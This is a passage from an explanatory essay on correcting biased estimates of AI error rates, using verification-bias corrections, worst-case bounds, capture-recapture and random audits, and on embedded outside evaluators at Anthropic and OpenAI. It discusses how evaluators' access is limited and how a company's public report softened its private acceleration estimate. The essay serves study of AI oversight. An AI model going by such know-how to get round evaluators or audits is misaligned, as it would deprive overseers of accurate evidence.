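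But they checked only a tenth of the answers that looked fine, so the 3 errors they found there suggest about 30 among all the answers that looked fine. There were probably about 70 errors altogether, a failure rate of 7%, and the person had suspected only 57% of them. The same correction lowers the share of correct answers that had looked suspicious, from 41% among those they checked to about 6% overall.

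Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. Patients whose scan suggests disease are more likely to have the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so a study of only biopsied patients overstates how well the scan detects disease. Doctors call this problem *verification bias*.

The correction assumes that, among answers that looked equally suspicious, the ones a person checked were no more likely to be wrong than the ones they didn't check. That fails if they picked the 90 on a hunch. If those 90 were three times as likely to be wrong as the other 810, the answers that looked fine would contain about 12 errors, not 30, and the person's detection rate would be 77%. Choosing the 90 with dice or a random number generator avoids the problem. Someone who never checks an answer that looks fine can't make the correction.

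### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the reviewer doesn't know how colleagues choose what to send, only that they produced 2,000 outputs. The failure rate would be 3% if the 1,845 outputs the reviewer never saw were all fine, and 95% if they all failed. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should start from such bounds, because they require no assumptions about the missing cases.

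Without added assumptions, the gap between the bounds equals the share of cases that nobody checked, so studying the same 155 outputs more closely won't narrow it. Colleagues tend to send outputs that look odd, so the unseen ones probably fail no more often than those the reviewer saw. Assuming this lowers the upper bound from 95% to 39%. Manski argues that each added assumption makes the answer more precise but less believable, so readers should be able to see which assumption narrowed the bounds. The earlier estimate that agents' own failures account for 13% to 25% of pull requests came from bounding the unexplained rejections in this way.

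Wide bounds can be enough for a decision. If a company would check every output whenever the failure rate is above 1%, the reviewer's lower bound of 3% is enough for it to decide to check them all.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the total number of errors in a set of outputs if two people check the same outputs separately.

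Suppose Ann finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, and 24 of these are errors they both found. Ann found 24 of Ben's 30, so her detection rate seems to be 80%. The 40 errors she found would then be 80% of the total, so the total would be 50. Together they found 46, so they both missed about 4.

The method assumes that Ann is no more likely to find an error that Ben found than one he missed. Suppose instead that there are 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, and that each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each will list about 58 errors and they will share about 49, which gives an estimated total of 69. They have found 67 between them, so they will conclude that they missed about two, when they actually missed 33.

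Shared blind spots like this are likely when both reviewers have the same training or use the same checking tool. The bugs that only Claude Mythos found suggest that leading AI models share blind spots too. Pairing a person with a model, or one reviewer who looks up sources with another who redoes the calculations, should reduce the overlap in what they miss. But if they look for different kinds of error, few errors will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. The result is most useful as a warning that many errors probably remain when two careful people's lists barely overlap.

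### Collecting a better sample

All these corrections are substitutes for a random sample of ordinary outputs. If an auditor picks 200 of last month's outputs at random and finds 10 failures, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 9%. Checking 200 outputs at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. It is best to pick the outputs after people have finished with them, so that nobody takes more care with the ones the auditor will see. If the audit finds no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

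The auditor still has to recognise a failure, and mixing in items whose quality is already known can test this. Known-good items show how often the auditor rejects sound work, as the human-written patches did in METR's study of maintainers. Planted errors show how many faults the auditor misses. The audit must be blind, because an auditor who can tell which items are tests will treat them differently. The results provide the *d* and *f* used in the correction for detection.

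To measure improvement, the auditor should give each new model the same tasks, because users tend to bring harder work to better models. Fixed tasks become less useful over time, though, as they leak into training data or stop resembling what people use the models for.

METR faced several of these problems when its second productivity trial lost the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR lists six other approaches, which reduce different problems.

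| Approach | What it improves | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More developers may agree to work without AI | A short trial covers little of a project's normal work |
| Records of how developers use AI | Nobody has to give up AI | Nothing shows how long the work would have taken without it |
| Questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time | People who would refuse a trial can take part | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
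| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | Developers can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No participants drop out | Success alone doesn't measure help to a person |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the results are less precise |

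A short, well-paid trial with fixed tasks would probably be the best single replacement, because it addresses both the missing people and the missing tasks. It would have to give up some of the realism that was the first trial's main strength. Blind review of the finished work would also help, because some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, and completion times don't measure that.

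### Repairing a survey

Researchers can weight survey answers if they know how the respondents differ from everyone else. In the imaginary survey of 10,000 programmers, enthusiasts made up only a fifth of the group but sent half the replies. If company records show which programmers use AI heavily, and those are the enthusiasts, the researchers can weight the enthusiasts' average answer of 3 at 20% and the others' average of 1.2 at 80%. That gives the true average of 1.56 instead of the unweighted 2.1.

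Without such records, researchers can pick some non-responders at random and try hard to get an answer from each of them, for example by phone. In this example, non-responders average 1.55 and make up 98% of the programmers, so combining them with the original respondents gives 1.56 again. But if most of the people picked don't answer either, the sample may still be biased by who chose to respond.

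Neither method helps when people answer sincerely but wrongly. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing. METR also cited its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Surveys behind Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants.

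After surveying 349 technical workers, METR recommended that AI companies ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers. METR suggests that these groups might give less biased answers than people describing their own output. A manager can compare several employees' finished work and has to decide whether the tools are worth paying for. But a manager who championed the tools wants them to look good, and may not see the hours that staff spend correcting the tools' output.

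METR would also like to take AI away from some participants for a month to see what they can do without it. It wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecast of a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027 with the gain they report then, which would test whether their answers are consistent but not whether they are accurate.

### Moving the observer inside

Statistical corrections can't give outsiders data on models that a laboratory hasn't released. Another remedy is to let independent observers work inside the laboratory. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the one behind the July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

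On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions to their reports but can't veto them, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The terms were very different for an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, although it didn't ask for any redactions.

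#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already started a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't use those models.

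METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. On Anthropic's combined benchmark score, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

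In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain, although it raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. If so, the finding is somewhat more convincing, because the team wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

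Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the case themselves. The company told METR that it was withholding confidential information that could help competitors. A reader who relies only on the unredacted material still has the benchmark range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is about as wide as METR's own range. The main thing they have to take on trust is the cause, because METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons for thinking AI is the main cause are redacted.

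The investigation also showed why a company's own account cannot replace an outsider's. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company had already passed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

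The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a reader of the public version could easily have assumed the figure was 1.2. That mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had at least as much evidence as METR, so a better sample wouldn't have fixed its report, which needed someone with less at stake to describe the same evidence.

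#### Twelve times faster at one's desk

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure and METR's estimate of a doubling measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the staff exaggerated wildly, even though METR had earlier found that developers overrate AI's help.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they may even agree. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If AI doubles overall progress through better methods alone, those methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of the work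 done, so researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Her model is very simple, and she calls the result very uncertain. It shows that dividing 12 by 2 is not a way to measure the staff's bias, but not that the staff are right. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

#### The terms at OpenAI

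In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce as outside assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more access and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses.

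Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The public will therefore learn only about released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

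These rules can keep the public from seeing some of the evidence the evaluators saw. Removing trade secrets does less harm than removing bad news, and Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But readers can't judge the removed evidence for themselves. They can tell only that something is missing and how much the evaluators think it matters.

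Evaluators who work inside a company also have a new role with its own pressures. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but evaluators who want to come back need the company's permission. Transluce, for example, hopes for broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't yet settled the terms. Evaluators may also come to share the views of the company's staff after months of working beside them. Rotating the evaluators, or having a regulator guarantee their access, would probably reduce both problems.

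### Revising one's own impression

One person can use several of these methods in a few days. Suppose an editor at a charity thinks AI "gets about 40% of its summaries wrong". Last month colleagues brought her 30 AI-written summaries of research papers, and 12 contained a false statement.

1. Make the claim specific. She means summaries of research papers by the model that the charity uses now, and she counts a summary as a failure if it contains any false statement.
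2. Find the denominator. The shared folder holds 400 summaries from last month. With 12 known failures and 370 summaries she never saw, the failure rate is somewhere between 3% and 96%.
3. Work out how the cases arrived. Colleagues mostly come to her when something looks wrong. She guesses that they are between 5 and 20 times as likely to bring her a faulty summary as a sound one. Dividing her odds of 12 to 18 by those ratios gives a failure rate between 3% and 12%.
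4. Check some ordinary cases. She picks 40 of the other 370 at random, compares them with the papers and finds 2 failures. That suggests about 18 more among the 370, or 30 in all, which is 7.6% of the 400.
5. Test her own eye. Before she started, a colleague had hidden 10 extra summaries with planted errors among the 40, and she caught 8. If she generally misses a fifth of failures, the real total is about 38, or 9.5%. With so few checks, anything from about 5% to 23% is plausible.
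6. Compare the range with the decision. Checking a summary takes her five minutes, and a published error costs about three hours of corrections and apologies. Since she catches four errors in five, checking every summary is worthwhile whenever more than about 3.5% of them fail.

She should therefore stop telling people that AI gets 40% of summaries wrong, but keep checking every summary. When the charity changes models, she can test the new one on the same 40 papers to see whether the answer still holds.
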